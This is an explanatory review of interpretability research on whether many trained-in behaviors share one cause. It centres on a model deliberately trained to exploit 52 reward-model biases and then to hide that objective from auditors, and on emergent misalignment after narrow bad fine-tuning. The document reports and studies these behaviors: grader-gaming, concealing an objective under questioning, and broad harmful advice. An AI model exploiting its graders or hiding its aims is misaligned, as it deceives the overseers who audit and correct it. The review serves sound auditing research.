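# Recovering a shared cause behind many trained-in behaviors with interpretability tools

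## What does it mean for many trained-in behaviors to share a cause?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and often also train it on scores that graders assign to its answers. These later stages shape how the model behaves, and they can teach it things that nobody meant to teach, sometimes dozens at once. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside models to find out what produces their behavior. One use for its tools is to find out whether many odd behaviors have a single source. If they do, one repair might remove them all, where separate sources would each need their own, and the same source could also produce behaviors that nobody has noticed yet.

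Several trained-in behaviors share a cause when one thing learned in training produces them all, so that changing it changes them all. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents claiming that reward models (automatic graders that score answers during training) favor several dozen quirks. The resulting model puts chocolate into recipes that have no use for it, gives a country's population whenever it names the country, and urges people to vote in answers about something else. These behaviors involve unrelated topics, but they may all occur because the model has learned to do whatever it believes its grader will score highly. This is hard to confirm, because a model that had memorized each habit separately could behave in the same way.

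### Same data, same representation, same objective

Behaviors can share a cause in the training data, so that retraining the model without one set of documents would eliminate all of these behaviors. Researchers estimate such links with influence functions, which approximate how much a training example increased the probability of a given output.

Behaviors can also share an internal representation, where one pattern of activity inside the network underlies the chocolate, population and voting behaviors. Or they can share an objective. A model whose objective is to produce whatever graders rate highly would adopt a new quirk once it learned that graders also rate that quirk highly.

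People often conflate these senses, which coincide in the simplest cases but can also occur separately. A single training file that lists fifty quirks could teach fifty separately stored habits, which would share data but not a representation. Bad medical advice and reckless financial advice come from different files but may still strengthen the same pattern inside the model. A model that has become sarcastic about everything has one pattern behind many behaviors, but the sarcasm serves no aim. An objective could also be spread so widely across the network that no single pattern represents it, and a tool that looks for single patterns would then miss it.

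Shared data can plausibly produce a shared representation. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) formalizes this idea with a persona, a consistent character that runs through all the fine-tuning examples. To express the persona, the model needs to recognize one signal in the input and shift its output along one direction. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason the effect would spread. A model may learn many personas from its pretraining data, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on wrong car-repair advice strengthens a bad persona because that makes the wrong advice more probable, and it also makes the persona's other behaviors more probable.

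The behaviors may instead be independent habits, or they may depend on several internal patterns that overlap without being the same. They may also share only a style or a format. The chocolate, the population figure and the appeal to vote are all additions that the user did not ask for, so a tool that detected "unrequested addition" would respond to all three.

### The tools and their formulas

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at each layer. The activations at one layer and one token form a vector $h$, which has 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model that Nadaf (2026) examined in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. A direction is a vector $v$ in the same space that represents a concept or trait. The further $h$ extends along $v$, the more strongly that concept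 or trait is present.

The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract averages. Collect texts $P$ in which the model shows a trait and texts $N$ in which it does not, and compute the difference in means:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies this formula to prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same formula for character traits to get a persona direction. The formula captures every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, warn that their direction for misalignment may also encode differences in content or style.

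Nadaf controlled for content by running the model on the same response twice, once after an instruction that presents the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that presents the speaker as careful. Since the words of the response are identical, the difference in activations must come from who is supposedly speaking. Nadaf also extracted a set of style directions and compared it with the persona directions. About 82% of the persona set lay outside the style set, so style accounts for some of it but not most.

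With a direction in hand, a researcher can intervene. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where a positive $\alpha$ should bring out the trait and a negative one suppress it. Ablation removes whatever the activations contain along the direction. With $\hat v = v/\lVert v \rVert$, the same direction scaled to length one,

$$h' = h - (\hat v^{\top} h)\,\hat v.$$

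Steering shifts activations by the same amount whatever the text, while ablation changes only activations that have a component along $v$.

Both methods need somebody to pick the direction beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabeled activations. It encodes $h$ into a code $z$ that has many more entries than $h$, and then rebuilds $h$ from the code:

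$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Here $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the matrices $W_e, W_d$ and the offsets $b_e, b_d$. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets SAEs out in nearly this form. In the version with an $L_1$ penalty, which *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) describes, training minimizes

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

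The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the entries in $z$, which penalizes codes with many nonzero entries, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction, which researchers can use for steering. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early demonstration on language models. Dictionaries have since grown much larger; for example, Wang and colleagues searched one with 2.1 million features.

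To find out what a feature stands for, people look at the texts on which it is most active. Ideally, the feature's value tracks a single concept, but often it doesn't.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence on shared causes comes from emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behavior caused by fine-tuning, where both the prompts and the harmful content fall outside the fine-tuning domain and lost capability is not the explanation. In the original case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then advocated eradicating humanity in conversations unrelated to programming. Most of the effect vanished when the same kind of code appeared as material for a security course. *What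 Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) notes that some questions bring out far worse answers than others.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the behaviors share a cause because the change is coherent and persistent across topics, which a collection of separate errors would not be. Nadaf contrasts two accounts. In the first, bad data serves as evidence about what kind of author the model is imitating, and training updates a single estimate of that author, which the model uses on every topic. In the second, training pushes the model along whatever directions help with the narrow task, and other behavior changes as a by-product because some of those directions happen to govern it too. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, because each explanation rests on a different mixture of code, data, models and training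 setups.

### Four tests

Suppose a tool has turned up a candidate, a direction or a feature that might be the shared cause. Four things should then hold.

1. The candidate is active when the model shows each of the behaviors, and quiet when it shows none of them.
2. It predicts behaviors that training never taught. If the cause is an aim to please the grader, the model should also act on grader preferences that its training examples left out.
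3. Changing it changes all the behaviors together.
4. Unrelated behaviors stay as they were.

Activity is the easiest to check and clearly the weakest test. Prediction is harder to pass by luck, because independent habits give no reason to expect a new one. How strong it is depends on what "never taught" means. Sheshadri and colleagues kept five quirks out of the stage that trained the model to act on grader preferences, and the model showed those five more afterwards too. But it had already read about all five in the earlier documents, so it generalized from acting on some of the preferences it had read about to acting on others.

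The test of joint change needs a control, because interfering with a network at random can also change what it does. In Nadaf's experiment, fine-tuning normally produced broad misalignment in 27.7% of answers. Removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced that to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. So these directions seem necessary for the behavior to form but account for only part of it afterwards, unless the later removal is too weak to show their full role. Nadaf's measurements can't rule that out.

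Sparing is the easiest test to skip, but without it, an intervention that breaks the model can look like a success. For example, a model that produces gibberish no longer puts chocolate in its recipes. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that ablating the refusal direction made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

Deciding which behaviors are unrelated to the shared cause takes some judgment. In Nadaf's experiment, the fine-tuning was meant to teach the model to give reckless advice in one field. That narrow behavior disappeared too, its score dropping from 0.902 to 0. This may be collateral damage, or the reckless advice may be another product of the same cause, in which case it should disappear. We can't tell which from the score, because Nadaf took it from the same alignment ratings as the main result.

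### Ten behaviors, one direction

Suppose, as a toy example of joint change, that fine-tuning has left a model with ten quirks. On prompts that invite a quirk, the model shows it 40% of the time, up from 2% before fine-tuning. Each quirk depends on its drive, meaning how far the activations extend along some direction. The rate rises linearly from 2% when the drive is zero to 40% when the drive reaches its full value, $a$.

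If the quirks share one cause, all ten depend on the same direction $u$. If they are separate, each quirk $i$ has its own direction $u_i$, at right angles to the others. In an intermediate case, the ten directions partly overlap, and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.5 (1 means they are identical, 0 means they are at right angles). Ablating a single direction has a different effect in each case.

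| What training left behind | Direction removed | The ten rates afterwards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | the shared direction | all ten at 2% | 2% |
| Ten separate causes | the chocolate direction | chocolate at 2%, the other nine at 40% | 36.2% |
| Ten separate causes | the average of the ten directions | all ten at 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Ten overlapping causes | the component they have in common | all ten at 21% | 21% |

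The third row is the treacherous one. A researcher who pools answers that show any of the ten quirks, in equal numbers, and subtracts the mean of ordinary answers gets exactly this average direction. Scaled to length one it is

$$\hat d = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_{10}}{\sqrt{10}},$$

and its cosine similarity with each quirk's own direction is $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.32. So on every quirky answer the activations extend along $\hat d$ by $0.32a$, and on ordinary answers not at all. The direction passes the activity test perfectly, in a model that has no shared cause.

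Ablating $\hat d$ exposes it. The ablation removes a fraction of each drive equal to the square of that cosine, or one tenth, and each rate drops by 3.8 points. The two averages are both 36.2% because the ten directions are at right angles, so no single ablation can remove more than a tenth of the total drive.

Steering can more easily make separate causes look like a shared one. Adding $\hat d$ with a strength of about $3.2a$ gives every quirk its full drive, and all ten rates rise to 40% together. With a true shared cause, a strength of $a$ would be enough. Anyone who saw only the ten rates rising together would conclude that the quirks shared a cause. A negative push of the same size also suppresses all ten together. Steering results are therefore more informative about a shared cause when accompanied by an ablation, or at least a comparison of the strengths required.

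Real models probably belong near the bottom row more often than at either extreme. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions with a substantial component in common. Wang and colleagues identified ten features that each steer misalignment. The directions of these features are more similar to one another than random directions are, but they are not identical, and they have different effects. Steering with the "toxic persona" feature produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Whether ten such features count as one cause or several depends partly on how much overlap one requires.

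### Why co-activation cannot settle it

Like the average direction, a feature can be active across many behaviors without causing them. For example, the network might contain a feature that activates whenever an answer has just gone off topic. It would be active after every quirk, but ablating it would change nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues found a single SAE feature that is active where their model cites populations, recommends movies or encourages voting, and they took it as a sign of a common mechanism. They may be right, but they neither steered with the feature nor ablated it, and in the original model the same feature responds mostly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry.

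*BLOCK-EM* (2026) first compares average feature activations before and after fine-tuning, which is a form of model diffing. This yields only a list of candidate features, and further stages have to separate those that cause misalignment from those that merely accompany it.

Correlations among the behaviors themselves have the same problem. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehavior in 104 fine-tuned models and estimated how many independent dimensions the changes spanned, from 1 if all eight changed together to 8 if each changed independently. They got 1.63, compared with about 7.4 after shuffling the labels, and one component explained 77.5% of the variance. Deception and help with weapons of mass destruction varied partly independently of the rest. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports a similar result for 37 behaviors across 24 models, where a single factor explained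 60.2% of the variance.

These numbers are striking, but they compare models with one another. If fine-tuning affects some models more strongly than others, the strongly affected models would score higher on all eight kinds of misbehavior even if each had eight unconnected habits. Qwen3.8-27B may be an example in the data of Domingues and colleagues. It hardly changed on any of the eight, and they suspect that their fine-tuning method reached too little of its unusual architecture.

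Versions of this problem are old in philosophy and statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Hans Reichenbach's example of a touring theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady share tainted food on 10% of nights. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. Once we know whether the food was bad, one actor's illness gives no further information about the other's. Reichenbach described this by saying that the food screens the two illnesses off from each other. An aim to please the grader should screen off the chocolate and voting behaviors from each other in the same way.

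The data can fit that pattern even when no such cause exists. In *Three representations of the Ising model*, Kruis and Maris (2016) prove that three kinds of statistical model are mathematically equivalent for yes-or-no variables: one in which a hidden variable drives all the others, one in which the variables influence each other, and one in which the variables are independent but the observer has selected cases by an effect they jointly produce. Each has a counterpart here. The language model may have one aim behind all the behaviors. One odd aside may make the next more likely, since what the model writes depends on what it has already written. Or the researchers may have kept only the transcripts that looked strange enough.

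Interventions can distinguish between these explanations. If the habits cause each other, blocking the chocolate habit should also lower the rate of appeals to vote. If one aim causes both, blocking the chocolate habit leaves the appeals to vote unchanged, and only removing the aim reduces both habits. If selection produced the pattern, the correlation disappears when researchers sample answers at random.

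## Did auditors find one objective behind 52 trained-in biases?

Interventions like these are easiest to interpret in a model whose makers know what they taught it. The model with the chocolate, population and voting habits is a copy of one that Anthropic researchers built for an auditing game, in which teams try to discover what a model has learned without knowing how it was trained. In the original, researchers found a small group of internal features that drive several of the habits, which is good though incomplete evidence for a shared cause. In the copy, which outsiders can inspect, researchers have recovered many of the individual habits, a general theme and one suggestive feature, but they have not found a shared cause that anyone has tested.

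Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made the original from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed Anthropic model, for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, four human teams investigated it in the auditing game. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. AI agents have also played the game, and the Haiku model was later a target for Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and published the copy with its training data, but did not rerun the game.

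### Building the test model

The first stage trained Llama to predict synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford University study of reward models. The documents describe 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, Spanish answers that contain a color word, and answers that give an element's atomic number in parentheses. Another is a penalty for nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language. All 52 are invented, so Llama is unlikely to have learned the full set anywhere else.

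The second stage rewarded the model for acting on the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues took prompts from a public collection of conversations and sampled six answers to each. For four of the six, they told the model to maximize the reward model's score and to plan how in a separate section, which they later removed. They sampled the other two without these instructions. A classifier counted the biases each answer exploited, and this count served as the reward. For training, they paired one of the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt with one of the two lowest.

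The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, $p_0$ is the probability it assigned before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss shrinks as the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one by a wider margin than it did at the start.

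This stage used only 46 of the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues held out five others by removing every example in which one of the five had been applied or, according to the classifier, could have been. The 52nd bias, a special case, is that reward models supposedly give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behavior. A final stage trained the model not to reveal its objective when questioned. The training was meant to give the model the objective of RM sycophancy, which means doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly.

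### Biases that training never rewarded

The held-out biases help show whether the second stage taught more than 46 separate habits. Sheshadri and colleagues measured five of the trained biases and all five held-out ones. For each bias, they had Claude write 100 prompts where acting on it would be plainly out of place. For instance, the model might respond to a question about the diameter of a basketball by asking which sports teams the user likes. Both groups of biases became more common after preference training and remained so after the final stage.

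The original model generalized in the same way, according to a summary in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One of its held-out biases favored poems that end with an extra rhyme about the poem itself. Nobody trained the model to write such rhymes, but it wrote them more often as training on the other biases went on.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed the test models that researchers use to study lying and concealment. They consider the original's success on held-out biases one of the strongest checks in the literature that a test model holds the belief its makers tried to give it. They are more doubtful about test models built on open models that do not reason in writing before they answer, a group that includes the Llama copy, because it is hard to rule out that these models learned a response without the belief.

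Generalization in the copy also depended on the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues tried plain supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the preferred answers and minimizes $-\log p(y^+\mid x)$. The trained biases again became more common, but the held-out ones became rarer than they had been after training on the documents alone. With the same documents and preferred answers, the held-out biases had become more common when training also included rejected answers for comparison.

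Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that errors in their data filter led supervised fine-tuning to train the model against held-out biases. For example, a recipe in Spanish might add chocolate, a trained bias, but contain no color word, a held-out one. The filter should discard this recipe because the color bias could have been applied, but it stays in if the classifier misses that opportunity. Answers that do contain a color word are easier to catch, so the examples that get past the filter mostly omit the held-out bias. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model both to add chocolate and to leave out color words. In DPO, the rejected answer usually has no color word either, so the omission contributes about equally to both log-probabilities and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference is that only one answer exploits the graders' preferences.

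This explanation is plausible and has some support, since the classifier was instructed to ignore subtle or borderline opportunities. But Sheshadri and colleagues offer it only as a possibility, and testing it directly would require repairing the filter and repeating the supervised run. If they are right, supervised fine-tuning may have planted an objective along with exceptions for the five held-out biases, so its failure here is weak evidence that the method can't plant one.

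### Pleasing graders or following documents

The documents also describe the held-out biases, so preference training may simply have taught the model to behave as its documents describe, whatever reason they give. Its biases would then share a cause, but that cause would not be an aim to please graders. Under either explanation, the model would show the biases about chocolate, voting and everything else on the list. Only a model that aims to please graders should also act on a preference that appears nowhere in the documents, provided it learns that graders have that preference.

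Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by showing the model a set of news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points or for certain words. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer fit the preference. The preference belonged either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model whose objective is to please graders should comply more often when the preference belongs to reward models. This difference in compliance grew by 11 percentage points over training in the Haiku original, but only slightly in the Llama copy, with largely overlapping confidence intervals.

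An independent researcher ran a similar experiment on the copy, using five invented preferences, three questions and three groups that could hold the preferences. Sampling each combination 50 times gave 2,250 answers. These matched the preference 80.0% of the time when it belonged to reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers. At face value, the model accommodates all three groups about equally. The researcher estimated that the experiment could have detected a difference of four or five percentage points.

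The scoring may have hidden such a difference, though. It counted an answer as using bullet points if it had more than three line breaks, and as mentioning a historical figure if the digits 16, 17 or 18 appeared anywhere in it. Each kind of evaluator had 750 answers, 150 for each preference, so the result would be exactly 80.0% if four of the checks always passed and the fifth never did. The experiment also had no condition without a stated preference, which would have shown how many answers pass anyway. And it stated the preference openly in the prompt, so any helpful model would probably go along with it. The news articles are a better test because the preference there is incidental.

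The evidence that the model aims specifically to please graders is moderate for the Haiku original and weak for the Llama copy. Training the copy on some of the biases increased others, so something connects them, but it is unclear whether reward models have any special role in that connection.

### Feature 30277

Sheshadri and colleagues also searched inside the copy for whatever connects the biases. They used a public SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on Llama 3.3 70B. Unlike the SAE in the original game, it had never processed the synthetic documents, so it could not have learned a feature specifically for connecting the biases.

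They looked at a single position in each conversation, the token that marks the start of the model's turn. At that point the model has processed the user's message but not yet written anything. For each feature $j$ they added up its activation $z_j$ at this position over all the prompts $x$ in the preference data:

$$S_j=\sum_{x} z_j(x).$$

They then examined the 20 features with the largest totals, and number 30277 stood out. In transcripts, it is active both at the start of the turn and where the model acts on a bias. Besides the population figures, movie recommendations and appeals to vote, it responds to needless decimal places and compare-and-contrast lists. It is also active on the synthetic documents, both where they mention the Oxford study and where they describe the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues infer from its activity on the documents that the model has connected acting on the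 biases with what it learned about reward models.

A large total shows that a feature is often active at the start of a turn, but this is also true of features that respond to any conversation. Subtracting the original Llama's totals would have singled out what training changed. The researchers also knew all 52 biases when they looked through the 20 features, whereas a real auditor would have had to notice without a list that decimals, movies and voting belong together. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that, without an auditing game, they can't tell whether the feature would have helped a team.

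It is also unclear what the feature represents. The replication's opening summary describes it as related to reinforcement learning, but in the original Llama it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. These include text about machine learning and AI, but are mostly technical and scientific text. Some of the biases also look technical. Reference works often contain population figures in parentheses and extra decimal places, so a feature for technical writing could respond to these biases without any link to graders. That would not explain the movie recommendations or the appeals to vote, so the feature has probably taken on a new role during training. It is hard to judge from chosen examples how much of its activity reflects that role. A count of how often it is active where the model acts on no bias would help.

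Sheshadri and colleagues call this a common mechanism, but they did not test it with an intervention, so their only evidence is co-occurrence for five biases. The obvious test would be to ablate the feature and measure the rates of all the biases, along with some ordinary abilities. Anyone can run this test because the weights and the SAE are public.

### Suppressing the biases in the original model

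Anthropic did carry out such interventions on the Haiku original. The Transformer Circuits Thread study used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder learns features that reproduce what the network computes from a layer's activations, rather than the activations themselves. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute directly to any later layer. With these features, researchers can draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered which others and how they led to a particular output token.

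Anthropic trained the transcoder, which had 10 million features, on pretraining text and the fictional documents, but not on any conversations or demonstrations of biased answers. One of its features represents the reward-model biases. In ordinary text it is active almost only where the Oxford study or its biases come up, but in conversations it is nearly always active. The researchers wrote 100 short questions and statements and formatted them as exchanges between a human and an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. When the same texts lacked that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about Paris, which relates to the bias about poems. Five more features that seemed related to the biases were active in between 19% and 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the plain texts.

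In Anthropic's interpretation, fine-tuning tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant character. The attribution graphs fit this interpretation. In each graph, features for the conversation format feed into the bias features, which combine with features for the topic. This combination promotes an extra rhyme when the topic is poetry, and advice to call 9-1-1 or to vote when the topic is law.

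The researchers then inhibited the group of bias features, pushing their activity down while the model wrote.

| Behavior | Directly trained? | Before inhibition | After inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rhyme after a poem | no | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advice to call 9-1-1 after a list of law schools | no | 42% | 6% |
| Appeal to vote after the same list | yes | 56% | 0% |
| Chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup | yes | "Chocolate" | "vegetables" |

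The two middle rows come from the same experiment. Out of 50 continuations of the law-school answer, 21 mentioned 9-1-1 and 28 mentioned voting. After inhibition, these numbers fell to 3 and 0. This also bears on whether the biases cause each other. If inhibition had blocked only one kind of remark, the other could have taken its place, but both became less common.

These results are stronger than the evidence for feature 30277. First, the main bias feature comes from a dictionary that had never processed a biased answer, so unlike the average direction in the toy example, it can't be just an average of the behaviors it is meant to explain. Second, two of the behaviors that inhibition reduced are held-out biases, so a single intervention passes both the test of prediction and the test of joint change. The soup example also helps with the worry that the behaviors share only a style. The rhyme,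 the emergency number and the appeal to vote are all unrequested remarks at the end of an answer, and the graph for the poem does include features for adding something to a finished text, but the one-word answer to the soup question has no such remark.

Still, the evidence has gaps. The researchers inhibited the bias features as a group, so one feature may drive the rhymes and another the legal advice. Inhibiting them one at a time would test this. At least in the soup example, the researchers used negative steering, which can also suppress separate habits if it is strong enough. Steering unrelated features equally strongly would help rule this out, as would measuring the model's ordinary abilities. The sensible answer "vegetables" is only one piece of evidence that the model was still working.

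In the attribution graph for the chocolate bias, the path through the bias features is weak. Most of the support comes from features for other aspects of cooking, such as herbs, which promote chocolate directly. Anthropic concludes that training taught the model a "hardwired" habit of mentioning chocolate around recipes in addition to the general mechanism. A behavior can therefore start from the shared cause and become partly independent of it through training. Removing the cause later would then leave some of the behavior in place. This does not happen to every trained bias, since the appeals to vote disappeared entirely, but it makes held-out biases the better place to look for a shared cause.

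The first of the four tests requires a candidate to be inactive when the model shows none of the behaviors. The bias features show that this is too strict for an objective, because they are active in every conversation, including ones that give the model nothing to exploit. An objective can persist when there is no chance to act on it, just as a person who wants to be liked still wants it while sitting silently on a bus. The opportunity to act varies between conversations, and here the topic features supply it. An auditor who discarded every feature that is active in all conversations would have discarded the bias features.

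This was not a blind audit, because the researchers knew what the model had learned and their transcoder was trained on a corpus that included the fictional documents. They also present the example as a success among many attempts that gave no satisfactory explanation, and they warn that their method has a significant chance of missing computations that matter for safety. The results may not hold for the Llama copy, which was trained with DPO instead of the original's supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and which showed much less special regard for reward models in the news-article test.

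### What other tools recover

The remaining attempts on the Llama copy mostly turned up biases one at a time. Kocher and colleagues compared the copy's outputs with those of the Llama it came from. At each point in a text, a model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score called a logit, $\ell^v$, and the method computes how much training changed that score:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{after}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{before}}(x).$$

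It then finds the tokens with the largest increases at each point, usually the top 100, and counts how often each token makes the list, typically over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 unrelated web texts. On the copy, the most frequent tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin", "aluminum" and "population". Together, the tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. With Spanish or multilingual texts, color words also appeared, which match one of the held-out biases.

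Variants of "AI" took the first four places, and Kocher and colleagues see them as the overarching theme of the biases. Finding that theme is useful to an auditor, but it falls short of finding a cause. The documents discuss AI models throughout, so a model that had absorbed them without acquiring any objective might well favor the same tokens. The individual tokens also look more informative to someone who already has the list of biases. An auditor without it couldn't tell from "Kotlin" that the bias involves nullable types, let alone who is supposed to dislike them. Kocher and colleagues also cite earlier arguments that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to interpret.

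Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) tried to get the model to describe its own behavior. They trained about 600 copies of Llama to have one known behavior each, then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes any of these copies describe its behavior. They attached the adapter to the RM-sycophancy model and asked it 100 general questions. The model named 16 of the 52 biases (15 trained and one held out), compared with two without the adapter. It never mentioned aiming to score well with reward models.

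This could mean that the copy has no such aim, or has one in a form the adapter can't detect. It could also come from the adapter's training, in which the right answer was always a description of one behavior, so the adapter was never trained to name a reason behind many. Running it on models with several behaviors that share a known reason, and training it to give that reason, would help separate these possibilities.

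Asking the copy directly doesn't help. *Split Personality Training* (2026) found that the copy admitted to exploiting its graders 0% of the time under the paper's audit prompts alone. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to the copy and to the unmodified Llama. The copy answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, but no when asked whether that objective was to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. The unmodified Llama, which has no such objective, answered yes to both. The copy also affirmed a secret plan to take over the world, so even a correct confession from a model like this is very weak evidence of its objective.

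### Does concealment have its own representation?

The 52nd bias concerns concealment. If the model wants to please reward models and believes that they punish admissions about training, it should keep quiet about its aim without being told to. The preference training covered only the other biases, so this one was in effect a sixth held-out bias.

The model did not generalize to hiding its biases. After preference training it exploited them readily, and it also revealed them when an automated questioner pressed it. In one transcript from before the final stage, it attributes its odd habits to biases in reward models, then remarks that reward models give extremely negative scores to admissions of this kind. It believed the admission would be penalized and made it anyway. Persistent questioning may have overcome a real but limited aim, but a model that reliably did what it thought graders wanted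 would not have revealed the biases.

After the final stage of training, confessions fell to nearly zero, but the biases stayed about as common as before. If the concealment and the biases had a single cause, they should have changed together, so at least part of the concealment must have a separate cause.

The independent researcher who compared the three kinds of evaluator also looked for that source. The data from the final stage contain 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that conceals the objective and one that confesses it. The researcher ran the answers through the copy, averaged the activations at layer 50 over each answer, and encoded the averages with a public SAE of 65,536 features. The researcher counted 43 features that were more active on the concealing answers after a strict correction for testing so many features at once. These features showed no signal in a similar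 comparison between answers that exploit the biases and answers that don't.

The researcher then followed four features through training. The numbers below are differences in mean activation, concealing answers minus confessing ones.

| Feature | Original Llama | After the documents | After preference training | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
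| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | −0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Feature 53054 often activates on answers that open by praising the question, and feature 6725 on stock phrases in which a model calls itself an AI language model. Both differences are near zero after the first two stages and rise after the third. The researcher took this as a sign that the final stage, rather than exploitation training, taught the model to deflect questions.

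This fits the behavior, but the table is hard to interpret. Feature 53054 already showed half of its final difference in the original Llama, which had nothing to conceal. Feature 33404 has its largest difference right after the documents, when the model still confessed freely, so it is unlikely to be what makes the model conceal. A more basic problem is that every column describes how a model processes the same finished answers. The confessions discuss reward models and the concealing answers avoid them, so a feature could separate the two by subject or tone alone, without affecting what the model reveals in its own answers.

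The statistics also have problems, so the true count may not be 43. The researcher treated paired answers as independent samples, and a published list of five features said to have passed the correction includes one whose p-value is about six times too large to pass.

As with feature 30277, the evidence lacks an intervention. One could ablate the concealment features while questioning the model and see whether the confessions return. Suppose they did, with the chocolate and the appeals to vote unaffected, and suppose ablating feature 30277 reduced the biases without making the model confess more. The copy would then have one mechanism for exploiting its graders and another for hiding that it does so.

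## Does broad misbehavior come from one persona feature or several?

In the auditing game, researchers chose 52 biases and tried to give the model a single reason to show them. Emergent misalignment has no known cause to check an explanation against. A model fine-tuned on bad car advice may start recommending bank robbery, although nobody chose that behavior or whatever connects it to the car advice. The best-known candidate for this connection is a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o. Of the features researchers have tested in GPT-4o, it is the most effective at making the model broadly misaligned. Other features can also do this, but they produce different mixtures of misbehavior. So far the evidence fits several overlapping causes better than a single one.

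### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each field had three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. An obviously wrong answer might tell people never to see a doctor, while a subtly wrong one might recommend taking aspirin before the sauna to prevent nosebleeds. All the wrong sets made the model broadly misaligned, and the correct sets did not.

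To look for the cause, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before chat training. They then ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehavior, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature $j$ they averaged the activation over all tokens and prompts, and computed how much fine-tuning had changed it:

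$$\Delta_j=\bar z_j^{\,\text{after}}-\bar z_j^{\,\text{before}}.$$

They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most. Each feature's number is its rank in this list, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

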